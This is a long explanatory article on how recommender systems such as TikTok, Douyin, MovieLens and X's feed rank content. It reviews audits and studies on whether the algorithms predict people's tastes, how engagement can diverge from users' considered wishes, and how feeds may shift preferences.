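| Video B | 0.02 | 0.005 | 20 seconds | 0.9 | 0.02 + 0.01 + 2.00 + 0.45 = 2.48 |

Video B scores much higher than video A, even though the viewer is five times as likely to press "like" on A. But if each second of viewing counted for 0.005 instead of 0.1, A would score 0.61 and B 0.58. The company's weights would have changed, but its predictions about the viewer would not. A feed therefore depends partly on what the company wants. According to Smith, the document gave the algorithm four goals: "user value," "long-term user value," "creator value," and "platform value."

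The choice of how to measure viewing can change which video looks better. If video A is an eight-second clip that people watch to the end, and video B is a three-minute video that most people abandon early, counting seconds favours B, while counting completed views favours A. A study by He and colleagues found a similar difference with long videos on YouTube. People spent 28% less time on each video recommended by the new model than on each one recommended by the older model, but watched a 32% larger fraction of it.

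After ranking the videos, TikTok replaces some that are too similar to each other, such as those with the same sound, and applies rules that its staff have set. One rule excludes videos from accounts whose owners are under 16. According to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, the leaked document also proposed a daily limit on videos with the same tag, to prevent boredom.

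### Showing people things they may not like

A system that always shows the video it predicts will do best with a viewer may never discover that viewer's other interests. If it shows Dev only baking videos, it won't learn whether he likes pottery. Engineers describe this as a trade-off between exploitation (showing what has worked before) and exploration (trying something uncertain to learn from the response).

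Suppose Dev finishes 60% of the baking videos he sees. The system estimates a 20% chance that he is a pottery fan, in which case he would finish 90% of pottery videos. Otherwise he would finish 5%. On average, he would finish a pottery video 22% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05), so baking is the better choice for the next video.

But trying pottery could improve the feed later. If Dev turns out to be a fan, each later pottery video will have a 90% chance of holding his attention instead of 60%. There is a one in five chance of this 30-point gain, so the average gain is six points for each later video. The trial lowers the chance of holding his attention by 38 points, from 60% to 22%. If one video were enough to settle whether Dev likes pottery, the average gain would make up for this loss after seven more videos, which might take him only a few minutes to watch.

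TikTok says it deliberately includes some videos that don't match a person's known interests, partly to help them discover new topics and partly to learn what is popular with a wider audience. In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan argues that the app's design keeps these experiments from disrupting viewers much. They can swipe past an unwanted video and may hardly notice it, whereas someone who chooses the wrong video on YouTube has to go back and look for another. Narayanan observes that TikTok experiments more than its competitors and seems to give every new video at least a small audience, then shows the successful ones to larger and larger groups.

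In the same essay, Narayanan describes TikTok's algorithm as a standard recommender system. The computer scientist Julian McAuley reviewed the leaked document and called it "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff," according to FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021). He attributed TikTok's advantage to its huge amounts of data, highly engaged users and their willingness to watch whatever an algorithm recommends.

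Wei also doubts that TikTok has a secret algorithm, but he and Narayanan explain its success differently. Wei thinks the app's design produces better data, which makes the predictions more accurate. Narayanan thinks the design makes bad predictions less annoying, so TikTok would feel more accurate than YouTube even if both were right equally often. Both explanations could be true, but if Narayanan's matters more, a viewer's feeling that TikTok knows what they want is weak evidence that it predicts unusually well. Neither writer tested these explanations by showing the same recommendations in two different designs.

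### Keeping up with the viewer

A viewer's response can affect the feed in two ways. The quicker way is by joining the history that the model uses for its next prediction. The newer Douyin model reprocesses the latest 10,000 interactions each time the app requests more videos, although its summary of older interactions may be up to an hour out of date. The slower way is through retraining, which changes the numbers the model has learned about people and items.

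*Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes how ByteDance made retraining much faster. Its system learns continuously, whereas companies had often trained their models on stored batches of data, separately from the system that served users. Monolith matches each user's action with the information the model had when it made the recommendation, and turns the pair into a new training example. If someone buys a product days after seeing it, Monolith can still retrieve the earlier information from storage to make the match.

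The full model can take up several terabytes, so copying it to the live system after every change would be impractical. Monolith tracks which users' and items' vectors have changed and sends only those, every few minutes. It updates the rest of the neural network once a day, because that part changes more slowly. If a song becomes popular at noon, the live system could have new information about who enjoys it well before one o'clock.

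Liu and colleagues tested the value of frequent updates on a public set of advertising data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing would give 50%. The model's AUC was about 79.4% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with updates every half hour. These gains are small, but in a week-long live test of an advertising model, AUC was 14% to 18% higher each day with continuous learning than with batch training. Users and ads may have changed faster in the live test than in the public dataset.

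Liu and colleagues say that Monolith runs in BytePlus Recommend, a ByteDance product for other businesses. Their paper is therefore good evidence of how the company builds recommenders, but it does not describe TikTok's own feed.

Engineers use behaviour to choose between versions of a recommender as well as to train them. They give a new version to a random share of users and compare its results with the current one's. *UniFormer* (2026) describes a seven-day test on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, in which the new model increased watch time by 0.7% and likes by 0.2%. *SepLRM* (2026) reports changes in orders and sales per user for shopping on Douyin. A version that gets more of the desired response is likely to replace the old one, whether or not anyone understands why people responded.

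### What the system has learned

These systems predict how people will respond to the items in a catalogue, and at least one company has begun to add to the catalogue automatically. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that creates personalised video ads as well as choosing among existing ones. In a live test, it increased advertising revenue by 5.5% over the company's older system, compared with 4.5% for a version that didn't generate videos. The new ads were still judged by how people responded to them.

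The system has not learned the reasons for those responses. Three people might watch the same sourdough videos for different reasons. One wants to open a bakery, another finds the kneading relaxing, and the third is recovering from an operation and will watch anything. If the rest of their records also match, they will get the same recommendations, and all three may be happy with another sourdough video. But if the first person gives up on the bakery, the system cannot detect this until their behavior changes.

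A recommender that uses a language model might do somewhat better. Netflix's model can process descriptions of programmes, and it was first trained on general text, which contains plenty of information about why people bake. However, Netflix then trained it to rank titles by what members go on to watch and enjoy, and Li and colleagues evaluated it on those rankings. A model can rank titles well without working out why members choose them.

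A service can explain its recommendations in a limited sense. Hu and colleagues show how to break a prediction down into contributions from each show the user has watched. A service could use this to tell Dev that it recommended the bagel video because he had watched the one about sourdough. That would accurately describe the calculation, but it wouldn't explain why Dev watched the sourdough video, which may have been to keep his daughter company.

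## How accurate are recommenders, and do they know people better than people know themselves?

TikTok can check each of its predictions against what the viewer does next. Outsiders see only the feed, so journalists and researchers have tested the app by setting up fake accounts or asking real users for their viewing histories. These tests, known as audits, mostly measure how much a person's actions change what they see, which is easier to measure than accuracy. If a feed fills up with car crashes because someone once stared at one, it is very responsive but may not match what the person wants to watch.

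### Audits of TikTok

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal created more than 100 automated accounts, or bots, and gave each one a set of interests. The newspaper did not tell TikTok what these were, according to 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok’s Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*. The bots showed their interests only by pausing on or rewatching videos with related hashtags or images. TikTok first showed them popular videos, then narrowed in on their interests in a couple of hours, according to FlowingData's *Testing the TikTok algorithm* (2021). The Journal concluded that TikTok needs only one important piece of information, how long a person lingers over a video, according to Price's *Wall St. Journal Video Investigation* (2021).

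This is good evidence that TikTok can detect unstated interests. But a bot's interests are much easier to infer than a person's, because a bot lingers on a video only when it matches its assigned interests.

Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran a more controlled test in the summer of 2021. They paired bots so that one liked videos, followed accounts or watched some videos for longer, while the other only scrolled. They needed the second bot for comparison because TikTok's feed varies a lot by itself. When both bots in a pair only scrolled, about two thirds of the videos they saw were different. Of the user actions tested, following an account changed the feed most. Likes and watch time had similar effects, and the paper is inconsistent about which had the larger one. Boeker and Urman could not confirm the Journal's finding that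 watch time mattered most.

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) studied real people because bots have no tastes of their own. 347 TikTok users donated the data that the company held on them, which European law lets them request. The researchers analysed the first 1,000 videos seen by each of the 220 users who had seen at least that many. They counted a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end.

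A little over half of the videos met at least one condition. Some would do so by chance, however, because many unrelated videos carry the same hashtags. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20% still counted as personalised. They concluded that TikTok was drawing on users' interests in 30–50% of the videos. The lower figure is roughly what remains after subtracting all of the noise, which probably subtracts too much. Suppose that 20% of unpersonalised videos meet a condition by chance, and that every personalised video meets one. If half of all videos meet a condition, the personalised share p is given by

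p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5

which makes p about 38%.

This percentage doesn't measure how often TikTok's recommendations succeed, because a viewer may love a video unrelated to their history and dislike one that closely resembles it. TikTok also includes unfamiliar videos on purpose, so even an excellent recommender could score well below 100%. Bots that acted at random scored 31%, even though they had no interests for TikTok to detect.

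Vombatkere and colleagues then compared 40 users with highly personalised feeds and 40 whose feeds were much less so:

| Average for each group | Most personalised | Least personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Videos the user liked | 14% | 3% |
| Videos from accounts the user followed | 30% | 2% |
| Portion of each video watched | 93% | 84% |
| Videos skipped within a second | 11% | 9% |

They concluded that likes and follows drove TikTok's personalisation more than watch time did. Likes and follows are explicit feedback, so users may have directly expressed many of the preferences that TikTok seems to have inferred.

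However, the researchers also used likes and follows to decide which videos were personalised. Someone who likes 14% of videos will have liked about seven of the last 50, while someone who likes 3% will have liked one or two. The next video is therefore more likely to share a hashtag with a video the first person liked, even if TikTok ignores likes. Watching a video to the end was another condition, but most users watched most of each video, which left less room for a difference. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people probably like more videos when their feed suits them.

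In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat this work with new bots in early 2025 and got a different ranking. Watch time had the strongest effect, especially when a bot played a video four times. Likes seemed to make the feed more varied at first, and focused it only after about 1,000 videos. When the researchers gave bots a set of interests, about 36% of the videos matched them. This falls within the earlier range of 30–50%, but many of the matches could have been chance because the interests included hashtags as broad as "food", "fun" and "love".

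The new result about likes is doubtful too. After the experiment, the researchers requested their bots' data from TikTok and found that most of the likes and follows were missing. The same thing happened with ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website. TikTok may therefore have ignored these signals, which would make watch time look stronger by comparison. TikTok also banned 20 of the bots during or after the study. The results also depended heavily on how the study measured similarity between feeds. Feeds from different countries were mostly about a tenth as similar as feeds from the same country by a strict measure, but by a looser one most were about 65% similar, compared with 80–90% within a country.

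Mosnar and colleagues had trouble repeating the earlier studies because one team's code was incomplete and the other's was no longer available. The replication took them about nine person-months. They concluded that a single audit's findings often hold only for a short time, because the algorithm, the videos and the website keep changing.

The feed may also respond more strongly to some interests than to others. FlowingData reports that The Washington Post analysed viewing histories from nearly 900 American users and found that videos about mental health were "stickier" than many others. Watching one led to more of them, and they were harder to get rid of.

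These audits leave little doubt that what people do on TikTok changes what they see. They don't show which actions matter most, so nobody outside the company can say how much of TikTok's apparent insight comes from passively observing users and how much from their likes and follows.

### What 5% hearts can show

Narayanan gives a cruder measure in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay on TikTok's design, where he reports that viewers tap "like" on roughly 5% of the videos they see. He comments that "People are just not that predictable" and uses this figure to illustrate that even the best algorithm can fill only a fraction of a feed with videos a person truly enjoys.

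The share of videos that get a heart depends on how readily people press the button. If people heart 5% of the videos they see, they enjoy 20% of them if they press the button for one in four videos they enjoy, or 50% if they press it for one in ten. The more personalised group in the donated histories liked videos nearly five times as often as the other group, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from better videos and how much from a habit of pressing the button.

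The 5% figure also has no baseline. TikTok's recommendations would look impressive if a feed of random videos got hearts on 1% of views, but weak if it got them on 4%. The figure does show that most views bring no explicit sign of approval, which is a good reason for TikTok to look at watch time as well.

### Friends, family and Facebook likes

To test whether software knows people better than they know themselves, researchers need to have both predict the same thing and then check the answer. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), a well-known study of Facebook users, comes close to doing this. Its 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer model predicted their personalities from their Facebook likes, and some of their friends rated them on a questionnaire. The model's predictions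 correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own ratings, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings. Only a spouse came close to matching the model, according to Stanford News (2015).

This test scored predictions against what the volunteers had said about themselves. Software can predict those answers better than a friend can, but not better than the volunteers, who agree with their own answers by definition. If someone who considers themselves outgoing is actually shy, a model that detected the shyness would score lower.

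Youyou and colleagues also checked the predictions against outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. For some of these outcomes, the model's personality scores did better than the volunteers' own. This is stronger evidence, because the volunteers' view of themselves no longer sets the standard. But it compares two sets of personality scores, and someone who wanted to know how a person votes would usually ask them directly. The likes may also have included direct clues that the questionnaire didn't cover, such as a like for a politician's page. Facebook likes are also deliberate, so the model was working from a long list of small statements by the volunteers.

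*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that a recommender system predicted which jokes people would find funny better than strangers, friends and family did. The study used 33 jokes and recruited 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, according to *It's No Joke*. People were still reluctant to rely on the recommender.

That is an achievement for the software, since a husband or wife has had years to learn what their partner laughs at. But it doesn't show that the recommender knew more than the person whose laughter it was predicting. Jokes are a poor test of that, because people have to hear a joke before they can say how funny they will find it.

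### Predicting one's own taste

Films are easier to judge in advance. On MovieLens, a non-commercial website run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota, members rate films and receive predicted ratings for other films. From March 2023 to May 2024, its homepage asked members whether they had seen a particular film and, if not, how they thought they would rate it. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) published the answers in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*.

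Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used these answers to compare people's predictions with software's. They found 551 cases, from 277 members, in which someone guessed their rating for an unseen film and then rated it at least a day later. They tested the guesses against MovieLens's predictions and three models they had trained. One model used matrix factorization, another used the member's ratings of similar films, and the third combined all the software's predictions with other information about the film and the member. The researchers had up to 33 million ratings for training, including all those the member had given before making the guess.

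| Prediction | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The last column shows how often each prediction correctly ordered two films that the same member later rated differently. Random guessing would get 50%.

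Members beat all the software on correlation and error. They also clearly beat MovieLens on ordering, but their lead over the trained models there was small enough to be chance. This exception matters because a recommender's main job is to put things in order.

Chen and colleagues treat a rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = film's general appeal + member's generosity + personal match + noise

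If a film averages 3.5 stars and a member usually rates films half a star higher than other people do, the expected rating is 4 stars. If the member gives it only 2.5, the missing 1.5 stars come from a poor match between film and member or from an accident such as a bad evening. Software can estimate the film's average and the member's rating habit well when it has plenty of ratings, and it can use collaborative filtering to estimate how well the film suits the member. But the member may know that the trailer bored them, or that they love the director's earlier films and never rated them. After the researchers removed the effects of the film's average and the member's habit, members' guesses had a correlation of 0.63 with what remained of the ratings, compared with 0.47 for the best model.

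Adding a member's guess about a film to all the software's information reduced the average squared error by 26%. Adding the software's information to the guess helped so little that the improvement could have been chance. The member's earlier guesses about other films, even similar ones, did not give the software the same benefit.

These results seem to contradict Gilbert's speed-dating experiment, in which another woman's rating was a better guide than the man's photo and profile. But film fans know far more about films than those women knew about their dates. A film's average rating, the nearest equivalent to the other woman's opinion, correlated at only 0.25 with the member's later rating.

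The software caught up with members when it had more data. In 238 cases, members said they hadn't seen a film that they had rated at least a month, and typically about four years, earlier. Most of these films were popular or highly rated, and the members were among the site's heaviest users. Their new guesses had a correlation of 0.67 with their old ratings, slightly below the 0.70 for matrix factorization and 0.73 for the similar-films model. Because the rating came before the guess in these cases, they also make it less likely that members did well in the main test by simply repeating their guess when they rated the film.

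The sample was small and unusual. Members ignored 98.8% of the prompts, and only about 2% of the guesses led to a usable rating. People also tend to watch what they expect to like. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they had guessed at five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had guessed at one. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for this, members' guesses were still much more accurate than the software's. But the members were film enthusiasts, and the software used ordinary collaborative filtering. A model like Douyin's might do better, and Chen and colleagues suggest testing newer kinds of recommender next.

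The comparison also put MovieLens at a disadvantage. In 445 of the 551 cases, the film was among the hundred that the site ranked highest for that member, so its predictions were all fairly similar. For these films, the correlation between its predictions and the later ratings was 0.21. In a smaller and more varied sample it was 0.54, but the members' own correlation was also higher there, at 0.84.

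But in those 445 cases, the members were mostly judging films that the recommender had already picked out for them. They were good at saying how much they would like a film once it was in front of them, which is much easier than searching through thousands of titles for it. On TikTok, a user could take longer to predict their reaction to each of several hundred candidate videos than to watch a few of them. A recommender can therefore be very useful even if people can judge their own tastes at least as well as it can.

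### Do people benefit?

Recommendations can change what people choose as well as predict it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran an experiment with more than 1,000 MovieLens users. They randomly divided the 750 films the site rated most highly for each user into three groups. The site recommended films from the first group, only asked what the user expected of films from the second, and did neither for the third. Over six months, users watched about 3.0% of the films in the first group, 1.4% in the second and 1.2% in the third.

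The site had predicted that users would like all three groups about equally, so the recommendations caused the difference. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation also moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction. This may well have helped them, since it gave them information they didn't have. But it also means some of a recommender's predictions are right partly because it made the recommendation.

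The best evidence of a benefit comes from shopping. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a large randomised experiment at an online retailer, which Aridor and colleagues identify as Wayfair. Some shoppers saw products ranked for them personally, and others saw a standard list of bestsellers. The first group searched and bought more. Donnelly and colleagues used this behaviour to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to the buyer and what they pay for it. Personalisation increased it substantially, even though the retailer's algorithm also gave some weight to profit.

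Uğurel and Yabe (2026) point out in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that shoppers did not all gain equally. Prices may also matter. Aaron Kaye reports in slides on hotel recommendations that personalisation makes consumers better off if hotels don't adjust their prices in response.

The Wayfair experiment shows that personalised rankings are better for shoppers than a list that is the same for everyone. It doesn't show how they compare with rankings based on what shoppers said they were looking for. The estimate is also based on what people bought, so a lamp that someone regretted buying a week later could still count as a gain.

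## What happens when people's behaviour and their considered wishes differ?

If a shopper buys a recommended lamp and regrets it a week later, the recommender correctly predicted the purchase but not whether the shopper would be glad they made it. One such mistake does little harm, but a feed makes hundreds of these predictions a day and learns from every response. If people often watch things they would rather not watch, the feed will probably show them more of the same.

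### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the problem to that of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. They built a mathematical model of a media platform in the host's position. They assumed that the platform only wants its users to be happy, which sets aside the more familiar worry about companies chasing advertising money, but that it can observe only how long people stay.

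Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The reflective self gets to decide only when the impulsive self isn't interested. The model treats the reflective self's judgement as what the user really wants, and it has four main quantities:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while that self is still interested.
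- **W** is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time an item takes.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- **p** is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. The researchers call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self gains v − W from each item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This second phase lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Therefore:

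average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

The following invented example sets v at 2 and W at 1:

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

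Both changes lengthen the average session from five items to nine, but the first cuts the user's benefit by four fifths and the second nearly doubles it. A company that tracks average session length would see the same improvement from each. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a browser plug-in meant to re-rank a feed in the user's interest would have to rely on engagement unless it had some other information.

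If the company in this example keeps increasing the moreishness of its original feed, sessions reach ten items when p is 5/6, and the user's benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point the user stops coming, so the company would see engagement climb steadily until one of its heaviest users suddenly quit.

Moreishness can also come with real value, since a science video with good jokes may be both harder to turn off and more worth watching. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but is down to 4.2 when p reaches 0.8. Sessions get longer throughout, from five items to six and then nine. Higher engagement therefore goes with greater benefit only in the first part of this range, and the company can't tell from session length alone which part it is in.

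The model shows how people can engage more with a platform without benefiting more, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. It also leaves out some features of addiction, such as how past use can increase later cravings. Real platforms record far more than session length, and the researchers think even a small amount of other information about users could help a company distinguish content people value from content they consume on impulse.

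### Habits and good intentions

The same three researchers contributed to *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023), a commentary arguing that most algorithms rest on a mistaken theory of human behaviour. Algorithms need a lot of measurable data, and behaviour supplies it. Designers then assume that what people do reveals what they would rationally prefer and what is good for them. But people also act out of habit, in a hurry, or because of how the options are presented. An algorithm trained on their behaviour learns all of this as if it were preference.

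Most smokers want to quit, but a record of their purchases shows only that they keep buying cigarettes. Behaviour also depends on circumstances. People save more for their pensions when the money comes out of future pay rises than when it comes out of their current income. An algorithm trained on data from the first arrangement would infer that people like to save a lot, and one trained on data from the second would infer the opposite.

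Morewedge and colleagues also distinguish "wants", which are rewarding immediately, from "shoulds", which are better in the long run. They report that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that the algorithm recommends. This is their least convincing example, because a watch list may reflect what people think they ought to like, and someone who picks a comedy over a war documentary after a long day may have made a good decision. Morewedge and colleagues allow for this, noting that people may value news about the economy but feel that sport is all they can handle after work.

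The commentary cites stronger evidence from an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards they used Facebook 22% less than before and reported greater well-being. This suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. But most of their use came back, even though they now knew what life was like without it.

Morewedge and colleagues suggest that designers use what people say alongside their behaviour, not in place of it. They accept the psychological evidence that people often can't explain their preferences, and they note that behaviour can reveal preferences nobody knew about. They also suggest observing people for longer and using data from those who are already doing well, such as safer drivers or happier users. They recommend comparing what people say with what they do to find where the two differ.

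### An audit of Twitter's feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. The study recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first, based on predicted engagement such as replies and retweets, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like this one on Twitter.

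The researchers used the answers to build a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. The table compares the three feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results varied within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological | Stated-preference feed compared with engagement |
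|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | Lower |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | Lower |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | Higher |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | Lower |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 | Lower |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 | No significant difference |

Among political tweets alone, the engagement feed increased the anger that authors expressed by 0.75.

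Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their feed, so by their behaviour they clearly preferred the engagement feed. But users said they wanted its tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones (+0.06), and they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18).

This is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences can differ, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking generally gives people things they don't want. The overall result slightly favoured the algorithm. The clearest conflict was over politics, where people often stop to read things that annoy them.

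Ranking by stated preference also had awkward results. The third feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. People's deliberate choices therefore produced a more comfortable feed, which might reinforce what they already believed. Milli and colleagues avoided some of this by ranking less hostile tweets higher when a user had rated several equally. This variant contained much less hostile content without showing people more from their own side, but it added a goal that the users had not stated.

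The third feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets, and the engagement algorithm had picked around half of them. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that people were happy to read. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. And a quick answer about a single tweet isn't necessarily a considered preference, since a person could approve of each of a hundred tweets and still wish they had stopped reading sooner.

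A newer audit of X's feed, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), studied 715 American users in the autumn of 2024. It compared how important each user considered 19 broad values, such as caring and tradition, with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against their values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

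The researchers suspect that replies are part of the reason. People's likes and reposts generally matched their values, but their replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. People often reply to a post to argue with it. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded actions, but code the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Arguing with a post may therefore lead the system to show someone more posts they disagree with.

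Epstein and colleagues had not tested this explanation with an experiment, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. But if they are right, part of the problem is which behaviour a company counts. A repost and an angry reply are both engagement, but the repost is much better evidence that the person wants to see more.

### When recommendations change tastes

A feed may also change the tastes it measures. Suppose Dev, who likes baking videos, would finish 60% of them however long he used the app. He would finish only 30% of the first ten car-crash videos he saw, but would then come to like them and finish 90%. A system that chose each video only by predicting his next response would keep showing him baking. One designed to maximise his viewing over several months would show him the ten crashes. He would finish three fewer videos on average during those ten than if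 he had been shown baking, but 0.3 more for each crash video after that, so the system would break even after ten more.

This calculation closely resembles the one that justified testing whether Dev liked pottery. In that case the system discovered an interest he already had, while here it creates a new one, but his viewing record might look much the same either way.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to look for such effects before a company releases a new recommender. They train a model on past interactions to predict how people's preferences would develop under the new system. They then compare the result with preferences that they consider safe, such as those people would develop if they saw items at random. Their measure adds up the following difference over time:

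enjoyment with the tastes the recommender produced − enjoyment with the "safe" tastes

If Dev now rates crash videos 9 out of 10 but would otherwise have rated them 3, each video adds 6 to the total. A large total is a warning that the system may be pleasing people mainly by changing their tastes.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed the users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did the same less strongly. On the researchers' measure, the long-term system scored 35% worse than the short-term one, and the short-term one scored 40% worse than a system penalised for shifting preferences.

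The measure is deliberately cautious and can penalise good changes, such as someone coming to love opera through a recommender. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what a recommender could do if people's tastes changed as the researchers assumed. Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

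Recommendations might also do harm by failing to change tastes. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, the marketing researcher Samsun Knight describes a mathematical model he published in 2026. In this model, people enjoy a style of music more as they become familiar with it, up to a point, and then get tired of it. A poor response to a new style could therefore mean that the music is bad or that listeners haven't heard enough of it. Knight imagines an algorithm testing early hip-hop on disco fans in 1978. It might correctly predict that they wouldn't like it and stop playing it before they had time to change their minds.

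According to Knight, platforms can go wrong in two ways. Their tests may last only weeks or months, while tastes develop over years. They may also treat people's tastes as fixed and overlook the effect of their own past recommendations. In the second case, a platform can predict people's responses very accurately and still serve them badly, because its predictions are right only while it keeps recommending the same kind of thing. In the model, a moderate amount of error makes listeners better off because it gives them a break from familiar music and a chance to get used to something else, but too much error makes them worse off again.

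This is a theory, and the hip-hop story is only a thought experiment, but the theory weakens the connection between accuracy and benefit. Even if a system predicted perfectly what people would play next, they might have been able to develop tastes they enjoyed more.

In the MovieLens experiment described earlier, recommendations changed which films people watched and what they expected of those films. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on political opinions, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study.

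About 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed before the study began. Those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. The switch had no significant effect on which party they supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

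Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effects. Gauthier and colleagues' partial explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after going back to the chronological feed. This also complicates the use of explicit feedback, because a recommender may have influenced a follow that looks like a clear statement of what someone wants to see.

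The experiment shows that a few weeks of recommendations can affect people in ways that last after the recommendations stop. It measured users' opinions and which accounts they followed, so it doesn't show that X changed what they enjoy, or that it did so to increase engagement. It also doesn't show whether users would have endorsed the changes.

### Looking for better signals

A company that doubts its engagement data can ask people about individual posts. At a workshop cited by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already train models to predict how users would answer survey questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. They also agreed that ranking posts this way can make people more likely to keep using a service.

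These systems still infer what people want, since no one could answer a question about every post, but they try to predict a person's answer instead of their next click. Companies have far fewer answers than clicks to learn from, so answers are harder to predict. As a result, engagement remains the main influence on most rankings.

Another possible signal is whether people come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the idea that people return in the long run to services that do them some good. The researchers, who worked at Meta, recognised that impulse can bring people back too. They therefore tried to separate the two causes by their timing. In their model, the rate at which a person visits an app is

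λ = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is the person's basic rate of visits, the sum covers all their past sessions, and s is the time since each session. Each session is expected to directly trigger α₁ extra visits through its moreishness and α₂ through its usefulness. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly these two effects fade. The model assumes that β₁ is larger than β₂, so the pull of moreish content fades faster.

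For example, suppose an evening of prank videos and an evening of woodworking lessons each trigger 0.4 extra visits. Let β₁ be 4 and β₂ be 1, as in most of the paper's simulations, and measure time in days. Immediately after the pranks, the person's visiting rate is 1.6 visits a day higher than usual, but a day later it is only 0.03 higher. After the lessons, it is 0.4 higher at first and still 0.15 higher a day later. Because the total number of extra visits is the same, pranks and lessons can be told apart by the timing of those visits but not by counting them.

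Each item has one vector of numbers, as in matrix factorization, but each user has two, one for moreishness and one for usefulness. Once the software has estimated both user vectors from the timing of visits, it can rank items using only the usefulness vector.

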